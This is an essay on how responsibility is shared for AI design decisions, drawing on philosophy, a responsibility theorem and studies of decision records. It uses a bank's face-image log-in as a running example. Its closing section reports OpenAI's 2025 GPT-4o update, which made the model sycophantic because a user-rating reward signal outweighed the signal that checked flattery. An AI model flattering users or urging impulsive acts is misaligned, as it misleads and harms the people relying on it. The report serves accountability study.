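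Who controls the file matters because developers change jobs and managers can have reasons to alter records. The data science lead might leave the bank a year before a leak and lose access to the record of the manager's approval. Taking a private copy could breach a duty of confidentiality. If the lawyer deletes the privacy officer's objection, the officer may have to find other proof of having made it.

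## Is each person less to blame when a decision is shared?

Suppose a thief copies the bank's face images. According to the decision record, the data science lead recommended collecting them and the head of digital banking approved. If one person had made the decision alone, customers could blame that person entirely. It is less obvious whether these two each deserve half the blame.

On one view, each person is less to blame when a decision is shared, because a bad outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility that is split among the contributors. If ten people approved a design, each would bear a tenth. On the other view, each person's responsibility depends on what they did, knew and could have done instead. There is no fixed total to divide, so two people can both be fully responsible for the same outcome.

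Blame for a shared decision has no fixed total. If a bank and its outside supplier both ignored the same warning, a customer who finds out about the supplier has no reason to think better of the bank. The fixed-amount view may seem natural because compensation works that way. If customers lose €1 million and the supplier pays €600,000 of it, the bank has only €400,000 left to pay.

### Parfit's rescue mission

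In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) tested the idea of shares on an imaginary rescue. A lift can bring a hundred trapped miners to the surface if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. Three people are ready, and a fourth can either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly. In Philosophy Now's reprint of the case, a fifth person will take the empty place on the platform if the fourth goes elsewhere.

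| | The fourth person joins the platform | The fourth person goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Miners saved | 100 | 100 |
| Other people saved | 0 | 10 |
| Total saved | 100 | 110 |
| The fourth person's share | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 | 10 |

Someone who wanted the largest share would join the platform, since a share of 25 lives is more than 10. Ten people would then die needlessly, because the miners would be saved either way. Parfit concludes that people should consider the difference their choice makes, not their share of what the group achieves.

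The example shows that shares of responsibility are a bad guide for someone who is still deciding. The last of ten managers to approve the face images might think that a tenth of the responsibility for a possible leak is tolerable. But if that manager could have stopped the project by refusing, doing so would have prevented the whole leak. The example doesn't settle how to blame people for a harm, because it concerns what to do and involves a benefit.

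If we look only at the difference each person makes, an engineer who builds the image store can also say that the bank would have found someone else to build it, so refusing would have changed nothing. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports the philosopher Ben Eggleston's objection that this answer commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, which conflicts with his reasons for rejecting shares. The objection is a problem for Parfit's theory, but it doesn't support the fixed-amount view, because taking part could matter without each participant's responsibility shrinking as others join.

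In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives the engineer a simpler reply. If "someone else would have done it" excuses this engineer, it would also excuse the replacement, and the replacement's replacement, so nobody would be responsible for the store even though somebody built it. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no other act were sufficient to produce that outcome.

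### Zimmerman's objection to shares

Michael Zimmerman applied a similar criticism to responsibility in his 1985 article *Sharing Responsibility*. He agreed that several people can be responsible for one outcome, but denied that any of them is less responsible simply because the others are too.

Suppose two engineers at the bank, working separately, each make a careless change that is enough on its own to expose the face images. It would be strange for the first to deserve less blame because the second happened to be careless on the same day. The first engineer would have made the same change, with the same knowledge, if the second had been careful.

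Now suppose the store has two locks and each engineer disables one, so that the leak needs both mistakes. Zimmerman would hold each engineer just as responsible as before, since every cause depends on other conditions. This seems less convincing, because neither mistake alone was enough to expose anything, and it is reasonable to think that someone who contributes only part of a cause is less responsible for the result.

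Even so, the reduction does not depend on other people being involved. If a power cut had disabled the second lock, the first engineer would have contributed just as small a part of the cause, with nobody to share the blame.

### When someone does deserve less blame

People who take part in a group decision often deserve less blame than someone who decides alone. Thompson defends the standard view that people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Working in a large organisation can reduce a person's causal contribution, knowledge and freedom to choose.

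A junior engineer at the bank may have very little control. The engineer could refuse to set up the image store and perhaps lose the job, while the head of digital banking could cancel the project with an email. But people with limited options still have some responsibility. Thompson points out that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked the choices they had, and he recommends judging them by the alternatives they realistically had. The engineer might have been unable to stop the collection but able to report that the store had no encryption.

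Dividing work also leaves each person knowing less. The head of digital banking may not know how a thief could get into the store, and the engineer may not know that the bank rejected a one-time code. Ignorance excuses people only if they did not choose it and were not negligent. If the bank rewards teams for releasing products quickly, a competent executive should expect some of them to neglect security, so being unable to predict which employee would do it is no excuse.

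People probably have the best case for reduced blame when they reasonably relied on others. No one at the bank could check every line of code, the law on biometric data and the security of every server. If the data science lead asks a qualified security engineer to test the store, gets a clear report and has no reason to doubt it, the lead has behaved well even if the report turns out to be wrong. A lead who knew the engineer had only an hour for the test could not rely on the report in the same way.

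These are good reasons to blame someone less, but they all concern that person's own situation. If ten people approve a decision, one who had full knowledge and could easily have refused is no less to blame because the other nine also approved it.

### The problem of many hands

Judging every individual in this way takes a lot of information, which investigators may not have. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone to hold responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. Thompson named it in 1980 when writing about government officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996 and named three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting firms own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum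 co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software faults combined with weak safety design to cause the overdoses, and programmers, safety engineers, managers and hospital staff all played some part. The number of contributors made it hard to find out who deserved blame, but it did not mean that nobody did.

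Thompson thinks investigators give up too soon on finding the individuals responsible. He advises them to describe the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to name the person responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to name those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. At the bank, many people were responsible for the leak, but perhaps only two for the failure to test the one-time code before release.

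The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) quotes the commission's complaint that "information was not shared" and argues that readers cannot tell who failed to share it. They therefore cannot tell which jobs need to change.

Thompson also accepts that after investigators have blamed everyone as far as they fairly can, the harm may still be far greater than all the individual faults combined. Someone who holds the fixed-amount view would have to assign the remaining blame, and might put it on people who made small mistakes. Thompson assigns it to no one. Instead, he would appoint people to find and correct weaknesses in the organisation, so that others can hold these people responsible next time if they fail to do so. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is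 difficult because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it. As he admits, this involves more people, although their duties are clearer.

### Floridi's responsibility without fault

Some harms may involve no individual fault. Suppose one team at the bank stores voice recordings, another stores face images and a third stores dates of birth. Each collection might be harmless alone, but a thief who obtained all three could impersonate a customer. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) argues that ethics has neglected such cases because it concentrates on what people intend.

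He proposes that everyone whose actions helped cause the harm should be held fully responsible by default. The method has five steps: identify the harm, identify the network of people and systems that caused it, assign full responsibility to each of them, correct the outcome, and repeat until the result is acceptable. Someone who can show they were not involved can escape responsibility, and the circumstances may justify assigning others less responsibility.

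Two Dutch Supreme Court cases illustrate when full responsibility makes sense. Dutch traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the court held all three cyclists in one group fully responsible, including the two who had been riding lawfully until the third arrived, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. The court had ruled differently in 1931, in a case where three boats were allowed to moor side by side on a river and a fourth joined them. It held only the fourth responsible, since moving would have been much harder for the others.

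The bank could use the same test. A team that can delete the dates of birth it stores in an afternoon is like a cyclist, while one that would have to rebuild the whole payment system is more like one of the boats already at the mooring.

Floridi concedes that it is sometimes unfair to hold people responsible for harm that they neither intended nor could have prevented. But he replies that people will know the rule in advance, and that it is meant to make them more careful, not to punish them. He expects that the more people face responsibility, the more likely one of them is to urge caution. He also recognises that the burden may fall unevenly, since cautious people will do more than reckless ones and a successful executive can challenge a boss more safely than a young employee can.

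This is a good argument for making all three teams answer for the combined data, but a weaker one for thinking they all deserve blame. A rule can be useful because it makes people check each other's work, even if some of them did nothing blameworthy.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, adapt Floridi's approach to software that other people reuse. They distinguish cases in which the original developers have little responsibility for later uses from cases in which they have more. The maker of a sound compiler, a tool that translates code into instructions for a machine, has little responsibility for what others build with it. The makers of a special-purpose program that matches DNA samples have more, partly because the data is so sensitive. The bank's face-matching model resembles the DNA program.

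An intermediate possibility is what the philosopher Trystan Goetze calls "moral entanglement". Developers may owe a response to people harmed by their software, and feel shame about the harm, without deserving blame, much as parents might respond to something their child has done. Grodzinsky and colleagues accept this for some cases, but not for developers who failed to look for foreseeable dangers. They reject the idea that a system's sophistication automatically protects its developers from responsibility.

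### Can the bank itself be to blame?

Another way to deal with harm that exceeds the individual faults is to blame the organisation. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

They rely partly on the fact that a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. Suppose that three managers will each support face images only if they answer yes to three questions:

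| | Is impersonation a serious problem? | Would face images reduce it? | Is the risk to privacy acceptable? | Should the bank collect them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimously no |

If the managers vote on each question separately and the majority answers decide the outcome, the bank will collect the images even though all three managers oppose it. A record of only the majority answers would give a coherent set of reasons that no manager accepted in full.

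Pettit also uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The inquiry found failings throughout the company. Manslaughter prosecutions failed, partly because communication within the company was so poor that it was hard to prove what particular managers knew. If only individuals can be responsible, a badly run firm might protect its staff by keeping them ignorant.

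But blaming the company does not clear its managers. Some of them had let the poor communication continue, and the three managers at the bank chose a voting procedure without checking what outcomes it could produce. They may be responsible for these earlier choices even if they could not have foreseen the exact result.

We also can't infer from the company's responsibility how much its members bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a continuing dispute over whether a group's responsibility passes to its members at all. Dividing it equally among the bank's employees would mean blaming a cashier for face images they had never heard of. Thompson thinks society should fine and condemn organisations whether or not they are truly moral agents, but that doing so isn't enough.

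### Naumov and Tao's theorem

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that designing a procedure that always leaves exactly one person responsible is harder than it may seem.

In this model, people make decisions in turn, each knowing everything the others have already done. The procedure is a tree in which one named person chooses the branch at each branching point, and every path ends in an outcome. A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more people meet this test for the same outcome.

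A "dictator" in their sense is someone who can guarantee any possible outcome, whatever the others do. An "elected dictatorship" is a procedure in which every path passes through a point where somebody has this power. Their main theorem is that any procedure of the kind they study that never diffuses responsibility must be an elected dictatorship. If only two people take part in such a procedure, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

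If someone could have ruled out the eventual outcome before the last person to make a real choice did so, both could have prevented it, so both are responsible. To avoid shared responsibility, every earlier step must leave all the outcomes open until one person chooses among them. With two people, reaching that position is like a game that one of them must be able to win, so that person effectively controls the result from the beginning.

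With three people, a decision process can start without a dictator, even if one person always controls the outcome by the end. The bank's data science lead might send a proposal either to the privacy officer or straight to the head of digital banking. If the officer receives it and has no serious concerns, the officer returns it to the lead, who decides alone. Otherwise, the head of digital banking decides alone.

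The theorem holds in only one direction, because a procedure can have a dictator and still diffuse responsibility. In Naumov and Tao's simplified model of US lawmaking, Congress is a dictator because it can guarantee either result, by killing a bill or by passing it over the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress then lets it die, both are responsible for its failure, since either could have made it law.

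The theorem also doesn't cover votes that people cast at the same time. Such a majority vote can avoid diffusion without a dictator, but this helps little when there are three or more voters. No single voter could have guaranteed a different result, so by this test nobody is responsible and there is no responsibility to share.

### A proposal and a decision

The simplest case for an AI project has two steps. A developer may propose using face data, and if so, the client accepts or refuses. The client cannot adopt face data that nobody has proposed. There are two outcomes, since the system either uses the data or does not:

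| What happens | Could the developer have guaranteed the other outcome? | Could the client? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer proposes face data and the client accepts | Yes, by not proposing it | Yes, by refusing | Both |
| The developer proposes it and the client refuses | No, because the client could refuse anyway | Yes, by accepting | Only the client |
| The developer never proposes it | No, because the client might have refused | No, because there was nothing to accept | Neither |

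Either the client or the developer can block the use of face data, but neither can impose it, so neither is a dictator. By the theorem, responsibility must be shared somewhere, and here they share it when the system uses the data. The client would be solely responsible only if the two sides let the client order the use of face data without waiting for a proposal. The developer would then only be giving advice.

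On Naumov and Tao's test, the data science lead is not responsible for the choice of face images if the head of digital banking could have made it without the lead's recommendation. If the project needed that recommendation to go ahead, both are responsible. Readers can't tell from the word "recommended" in the bank's record which was the case.

The last row of the table is a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no individual is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a graver example. In many US states, a prisoner facing execution can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have ensured clemency either, because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner was innocent, then by this test neither the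 board nor the governor is responsible for the death.

A gap in responsibility over face data may do customers no harm. The gap looks worse if the option nobody proposes is a safeguard. Suppose the developer knows that a one-time code would protect accounts without any face images, but never mentions it because it would be dull to build. The developer escapes responsibility because they could not have guaranteed that the client would accept the code, but most people would still blame them.

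They would be right to, and the test is too narrow to fully account for blame. *Being implicated* describes three passers-by who ignore a man trapped under a beam. Any two of them could have lifted it, but none could have lifted it alone. Each had no good reason for ignoring his cries, and it seems fitting to be indignant at each of them over his death, even though none could have guaranteed his rescue. Jiang and Naumov mention another kind of responsibility, which falls on anyone whose action guaranteed the outcome. That kind would cover the clemency board. By staying silent, the developer guaranteed that the client would not adopt the code.

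Responsibility also depends on how the outcome is described. If "nobody considered the code" counts as a separate outcome, the developer could have prevented it by speaking up, and the gap closes. This supports Thompson's advice to be specific, but a more specific description does not always give a more sensible answer. If "the client refused the code" also counts as a separate outcome, the developer becomes partly responsible for that too, because the client could not have refused the code if the developer had never offered it.

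Naumov and Tao base their test on the disputed principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. They cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated the principle in 1969 to argue against it. Frankfurt imagined someone who willingly does wrong, unaware that another person would have forced them to do it if they had hesitated. The wrongdoer had no real alternative but still seems to deserve blame. The theorem is still mathematically true, but it shows only who had the power to prevent an outcome. That power is an important part of responsibility, which also depends on what people knew and why they acted.

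### What writing it down changes

Neither the theorem nor the philosophical arguments cover decision records, so applying them to records is an inference. Writing down a proposal and its acceptance does not change what anyone could have done. The developer could still have chosen not to propose face data, and the client could still have refused it. By Naumov and Tao's test, then, a record does not change how responsible either of them is.

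A record can change what the people sharing a decision know. A client who reads that a leaked face cannot be replaced, and that nobody has tested the one-time code, can no longer claim not to have known these things, so the record may make the client more responsible for the face images. It does not make the developer less responsible, because the developer made the same proposal with the same knowledge either way. The signed document is now proof of what the developer proposed and knew.

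The developer may still deserve less blame than one who hid the risk, because this developer told the truth and gave the client a fair chance to refuse. That reason would be just as good if the client had never signed.

Sometimes the procedure around a record does change people's powers. If the bank cannot release the system until the privacy officer signs, the officer gains a veto. If the officer knows about the risk and signs anyway, three people could have prevented the collection of face images, but the other two could still have done so just as easily as before.

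## Do developers decide better when they must write down their reasons?

Having to write down the reasons for a choice might lead people to choose differently, though it doesn't change who could have prevented the choice. If the bank's data science lead knows from the start that someone will read the reasons for collecting face images, the lead may give more thought to using a one-time code instead. But the lead may also make the same choice and then write reasons that make it look careful.

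Requiring developers to record their reasons could lead to fuller documents, more discussion of ethics, or different designs. Customers have the most to gain from different designs, but researchers have the least evidence on whether the requirement leads to them.

### When people expect to explain a choice

Psychologists have tested what happens when people expect to justify a judgement to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed these experiments. The expectation improved thinking in some cases, made no difference in others, and sometimes made biases worse. People were most likely to think hard and question their own reasoning under six conditions. The review did not cover decision records in software, but each condition has a counterpart in when a team writes its record and who reads it:

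| Condition | A record that meets it | A record that does not |
|---|---|---|
| People know they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion | The team opens the record when it starts comparing log-in methods | A contractor writes it after the managers have chosen face images |
| They do not know what the reader thinks | The reader is an auditor who has expressed no preference | The reader is a manager who has already promised to cut fraud |
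| The reader wants an accurate answer | The auditor asks how the team tested each option | The manager wants reassurance before the launch |
| The reader asks how they decided, not only how things turned out | The auditor examines the rejected options | The manager checks only whether fraud fell |
| The reader is reasonably well informed | The auditor understands error rates and biometric data | The manager sees only the winning score |
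| The reader has a legitimate reason to ask | The risk committee can order the feature's removal | Another department sends every team the same form |

Timing matters because people who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments that support it. The head of fraud proposed the bank's weights before the scoring, which is a good sign. But if the data science lead wrote the reasons on 9 November, after the team had settled on face images, writing them probably did little to improve the choice.

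People who know what a reader wants can simply agree with the reader, which takes less effort than thinking. Experienced professionals may do this too. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, and not always the most accurate information. This is a problem for decision records, because they are often signed by a manager with well-known preferences. The bank would probably get more careful reasoning if the risk committee also read the record.

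According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability mainly reduces errors that come from too little effort or attention. It can't supply missing knowledge, so an engineer who has never heard that a photograph can fool some face checks won't learn this by writing a paragraph. Accountability can also make a bias worse if the biased choice is the easiest one to justify. At the bank, "we chose the option with the highest score" is easy to defend, even though the score depended on the weights. Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

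Asking people about their process also has limits. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of doing so but notes blind spots in that research. One risk is that a software team learns which boxes the auditor checks and focuses mostly on those.

### Five student teams and RESOLVEDD

Before they designed ECCOLA, the Jyväskylä researchers tried a business ethics procedure called RESOLVEDD, and that trial is a more direct test of written reasons in software work. The procedure's nine steps are to review the facts, identify the problem, list solutions, work out the consequences, assess their effect on people, consider the values at stake, evaluate the options, decide, and defend the decision against objections.

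*Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) describes how five teams of four or five undergraduates used the procedure during a ten-week course. Each team designed a prototype of a futuristic product. The students had to use the procedure, and they had two lectures on it and regular sessions with the teaching staff. At the end, each team presented a poster showing the ethical issues, its solutions and its reasons. The researchers then interviewed each team as a group. *Ethically Aligned Design*, a shorter paper by Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), covers the same five projects, so the two papers amount to one study.

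The student teams disliked the procedure but recorded their decisions, their reasons and the solutions they had discarded. They also discussed how people might misuse their products and whether AI would destroy jobs. Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that requiring the procedure increased the students' sense of responsibility, even though none of the students had chosen to use it.

Writing down reasons did not make the teams accountable. They could not say who would have to answer for their designs. Some passed the question to the end user, and others replied that they had built only a concept. This is not very surprising, because a team can justify a design very well without knowing who is entitled to question it, and nobody outside the course was going to demand an explanation.

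The interviews also suggest that some of the writing came too late to help. One team said of the procedure, "we only remembered it was there when we had already designed something". The same team got more out of ordinary conversations about ethics, and afterwards picked an angle from them that would fit the required steps. Another team said it aimed to make a product that the supervisor would accept. These students knew their reader and often wrote after deciding, two of the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock would expect little improvement.

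No teams did the same project without RESOLVEDD, so nobody can tell how much of the discussion the procedure caused. Vakkuri and Kemell leave open whether any other ethical method would have worked as well. An hour set aside for conversation might have been enough. They inferred the students' sense of responsibility from group interviews after the course, where students may have been reluctant to admit in front of their teammates that they didn't care. They defend using students by citing research that found only minor differences between students and professionals in software studies. That may hold for many programming tasks, but these students had no paying client and no customers who could be harmed.

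### Four ways documentation might help

A much wider review reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) analysed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence from practice or experiments. Only eight of the frameworks came with such evidence. For most of the others, someone had filled in the form for an example dataset or model, which shows that the form can be completed but not that completing it improves anything.

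They identified four ways in which documentation is supposed to help:

| Expected benefit | Supporting evidence | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It tells later users how to use a model or dataset responsibly | Practitioners say it helps them find suitable components and follow company policy | Many published model cards leave out limitations, and in one study many non-technical readers could not identify a model's basic purpose |
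| It helps teams discuss risks with each other | It helped some teams think about how to label gender in a dataset | Readers often skim the document and ask for a meeting, which may be impossible if another company built the model |
| It prompts people to consider ethics and act | In one experiment, people with documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted | They still struggled to plan what to do about them |
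| It improves development and governance in general | Practitioners say it preserves knowledge and prevents repeated mistakes | This is mostly a matter of impressions and expectations, and inaccurate documents can waste time |

Winecoff and Bogen say that evidence directly linking documentation to better governance is limited. Most of the studies they reviewed covered only one point in time, so they could not show whether a team improved after it began keeping records. The review was also not exhaustive, because they chose publications that seemed informative for their question.

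### Fuller documents

The best-supported effect is that people write more when someone requires or prompts them to. Otherwise, many write very little. According to Winecoff and Bogen, fewer than 30% of public model cards contain evaluation results.

For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners in large technology companies, smaller AI firms and consultancies. Many saw no benefit in documentation for the person writing it, and one wondered why anyone should spend time writing down what they already knew. The work rarely counted towards promotion, a start-up founder called it a luxury, and some clients told consultants not to prioritise it. Documentation was also tedious, because developers had to rerun calculations or ask several colleagues about a single feature of the data. If the person who built a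 model had left, the reasons behind it might have been lost.

The interviewees had found some remedies. Some organisations required documentation before a product could launch, or made it a task in the project plan so that developers had time for it. Others kept rough notes throughout the work and tidied them up later. Rough notes seem especially valuable for trade-offs, because a data scientist who doubts in March whether to use face images can't easily reconstruct that doubt in November, after the team has decided to use them, unless it was written down.

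A participant at a large company that built meetings around documents said regular check-ins made people write carefully, particularly when colleagues who did not normally see their work would attend. Those colleagues resemble the reader Lerner and Tetlock describe, who is informed and whose views the writer does not know. Consultants revised their documents in response to feedback until the client was happy. That probably made the documents clearer, but it also gave the consultants a reason to write what the client wanted to read.

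Better tools can also help. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool that shows the headings of a model card beside a data scientist's code, explains what belongs under each one, and points out empty sections. They randomly assigned 16 participants to work with or without the tool. Everyone received a poor model card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In the first, they chose between two models and documented the choice. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card.

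Three of the eight people with the tool added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, and none of the eight without it did. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics with or without the tool, random assignment would have put all three in the tool group one time in ten. One of the three could also use the tool only at the end of the second task because of a technical fault.

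The fuller cards were not noticeably more accurate. Bhat and colleagues had planted three inconsistencies in each card, 24 per group. The group with the tool corrected nine and the group without it ten. They caution that their laboratory study gives little evidence of whether prompts would work in ordinary jobs, since they had just told both groups about model cards.

Longer forms have drawbacks too. Most of the people who commented on the templates by Lucaj and colleagues worried that forms covering the whole life of a system would overwhelm someone working on one part of it. Developers would mainly record information that their tools could collect automatically as they worked. These records would include error rates but not the reasons for a trade-off.

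### When developers do not know what to write

Requiring documentation is less useful if developers don't know what to include. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers of generative AI models, which produce content such as text, images or speech. These developers publish their models on open platforms where others can download and adapt them.

Many developers were unsure which risks they could measure. One tested a model for gender, race and age bias because a well-known test was easy to run, but did not test how often the model made things up because few companies reported that. Another said he would document whatever was easiest to quantify. A developer whose model wrote stories saw no point in reporting its score on mathematics questions, but had no good test of storytelling. If the bank's team worked this way, its record would contain precise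 accuracy figures but perhaps only one sentence about how a stolen face image could harm a customer.

The developers also disagreed about whose job it was to document problems. One developer did not report bias because the training data was public and other people might already be checking it. Another team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card to show that it accepted no liability. Developers can paste in a disclaimer without thinking about the model.

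Developers doubted that anyone was reading their documentation. One had written at length about ethical considerations and never received a comment on the section about bias and limitations. Others had commercial reasons to say less, and one asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. The fullest risk sections came from developers whose organisations supported them. In one company, an ethics team tested the model and helped write the section on its risks, the only part the developers did not write themselves. This improved the document, but the developers may have learned less than if they had done the work with the ethics team.

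Tang and colleagues spoke only to people in the United States and the European Union who volunteered to talk about documentation. Developers who avoid documentation altogether may well be less conscientious than these volunteers.

### More discussion of ethics

There is reasonable evidence that written prompts can start people talking or thinking about ethics. Winecoff and Bogen describe an experiment on unprompted concerns, which seems to be Karen Boyd's study of engineers working with a problematic dataset. Many of the engineers who had no document describing the data still recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked, so a good question from a colleague might have some of the same effect as a written document.

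A form can also fail to start any discussion. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), spent several months observing a technology organisation that had templates, training and a supportive governance team. Data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One skipped the questions on fairness and validation and answered only those about data sources that helped with her immediate task. One team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. Another data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, told the researchers that the project had none.

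Nahar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had shown no particular interest in responsible AI. Each first filled in part of a Microsoft assessment form about one of their own projects without help. They then read two short AI-written stories about harm the project might cause and filled in another part. The researchers assigned some people ordinary stories and others stories designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one of the designed stories, a maintenance system gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and the lift eventually traps him for hours.

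People who read the vivid stories spent ten times more time identifying harms than those who read the ordinary ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm. Both groups had to fill in the same form, so the requirement to write can't explain the difference. People seem to need a reason to believe the question applies to their own work.

Listing more harms on a form does not necessarily lead to better judgements, however. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the vivid stories were too dramatic to seem relevant. A bank employee who had just read about a customer losing their savings to an impostor might become more willing to use face images, while a story about a leak might make them less willing. The team would need to hear about both risks and find out how likely each is.

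### Different designs

None of these studies shows that teams who write down their reasons build better systems than comparable teams who don't. They offer only individual examples. One RESOLVEDD team worried about misuse and decided to register its product to the owner's biometric data so that nobody else could use it. Some student teams that tried early versions of ECCOLA changed their ideas. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, one participant said he would be motivated to filter harmful comments out of his training data.

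These examples suggest that a written exercise can influence a design. They don't show how often it does, or whether the new design is better. The RESOLVEDD team's solution prevents one kind of misuse by collecting biometric data, which creates the same sort of privacy risk as the bank's face images.

Winecoff and Bogen also describe a study of Wikipedia communities in which people with different interests discussed a model's trade-offs and documented them together. The researchers found that this led to better-informed decisions about designing and using AI. This may be the most promising result for decision records, but the benefit could have come from the discussion, the range of people in it, or the writing.

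In workplaces, developers may recognise a problem but be unable to do anything about it. Winecoff and Bogen cite an observational study of a company whose staff understood that racial identity is complex. The company still sorted people in its data into racial categories that could not overlap, because business demands largely determined how it documented data. The bank's privacy officer is in much the same position, since writing down the objection to face images did not stop the head of digital banking from approving them.

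Researchers could test this directly by giving the bank's log-in problem to a few dozen professional teams, assigned at random to write their reasons before choosing a design, write them after choosing, or write nothing. Independent experts could judge the designs without knowing which teams had kept records, and count how many teams had tested a one-time code before asking customers for face scans. To separate the effect of writing from that of talking, a fourth group could spend the same time discussing the trade-off without taking notes.

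## How can a documented decision still harm people?

Suppose the bank leaves Decision 14 unchanged, and its record lists the four options, the objection and the people who decided. If a thief then copies the face images, the record will not have helped the customers. A record protects them only if it leads someone to choose differently, or to notice a bad choice and reverse it.

### Six failures and their signs

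A team may write down its reasons after making the choice. One sign is a record dated later than the first code or contract that depends on the choice. Another is that every rejected option has an obvious flaw and the chosen one has none, which is seldom true of real comparisons. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu argues that technical documents tend to give "purified accounts" of decisions. Auditors who arrive after a model is finished may not learn which alternatives the team considered or why it chose the one it did.

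The remedy is to open the record when the comparison starts and keep every version. Wu would go further and have an observer take notes while developers work. In late 2023, Wu tried this at a foundation building an AI system to report on conferences. Wu joined meetings, looked at code and interviewed staff. An observer can capture much more than a form does, but few companies are likely to pay for one, and Wu did not test whether observation leads developers to build safer systems.

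Several people may approve a record that none of them has read carefully. If ten managers approve Decision 14 within an hour of receiving it, without asking a question or correcting anything, each is probably relying on the others. The bank can give each approver one thing to check and ask them to write down what they did, because a note such as "I tried to open the image store without a password and failed" is more useful than ten ticks.

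The people a decision harms may have had no part in making it. In Decision 14, the entry on who is harmed is the bank's own guess, and everyone whose opinion the record mentions works for the bank. The team should talk to customers whom the voice check locks out while there is still time to change the design, then record what they said and what changed as a result, because a consultation that never changes anything is probably a formality.

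Objections can go unrecorded or unanswered. A blank dissent field on a disputed decision suggests that people objected only aloud or were afraid to object. An objection with no reply beneath it means that nobody had to respond, as in Decision 14, where the bank went ahead without answering the privacy officer. The person who approves a decision should have to answer each objection in writing, and a serious objection should delay the release until they do.

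Often nobody reads the file again. The review date passes without a new entry, or the recorded error rates come from a model that the bank has since replaced. The bank could set the decision to expire, so that the app stops asking for faces on 10 May 2027 unless someone renews the decision.

Finally, a team can explain a wrong choice well. This is the hardest failure to spot, because every field in the record may be complete. It is a bad sign if the record mentions no result that would have changed the team's mind, or if it gives exact figures for the benefit but only one vague sentence about the harm. Someone has to judge the choice itself and be able to overturn it, because adding fields will not solve this.

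### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

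A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. The company trains its models with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a trade-off, though OpenAI does not call it one, because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and a model that learns from their ratings may become more popular by becoming less candid. OpenAI initially assessed that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

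Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

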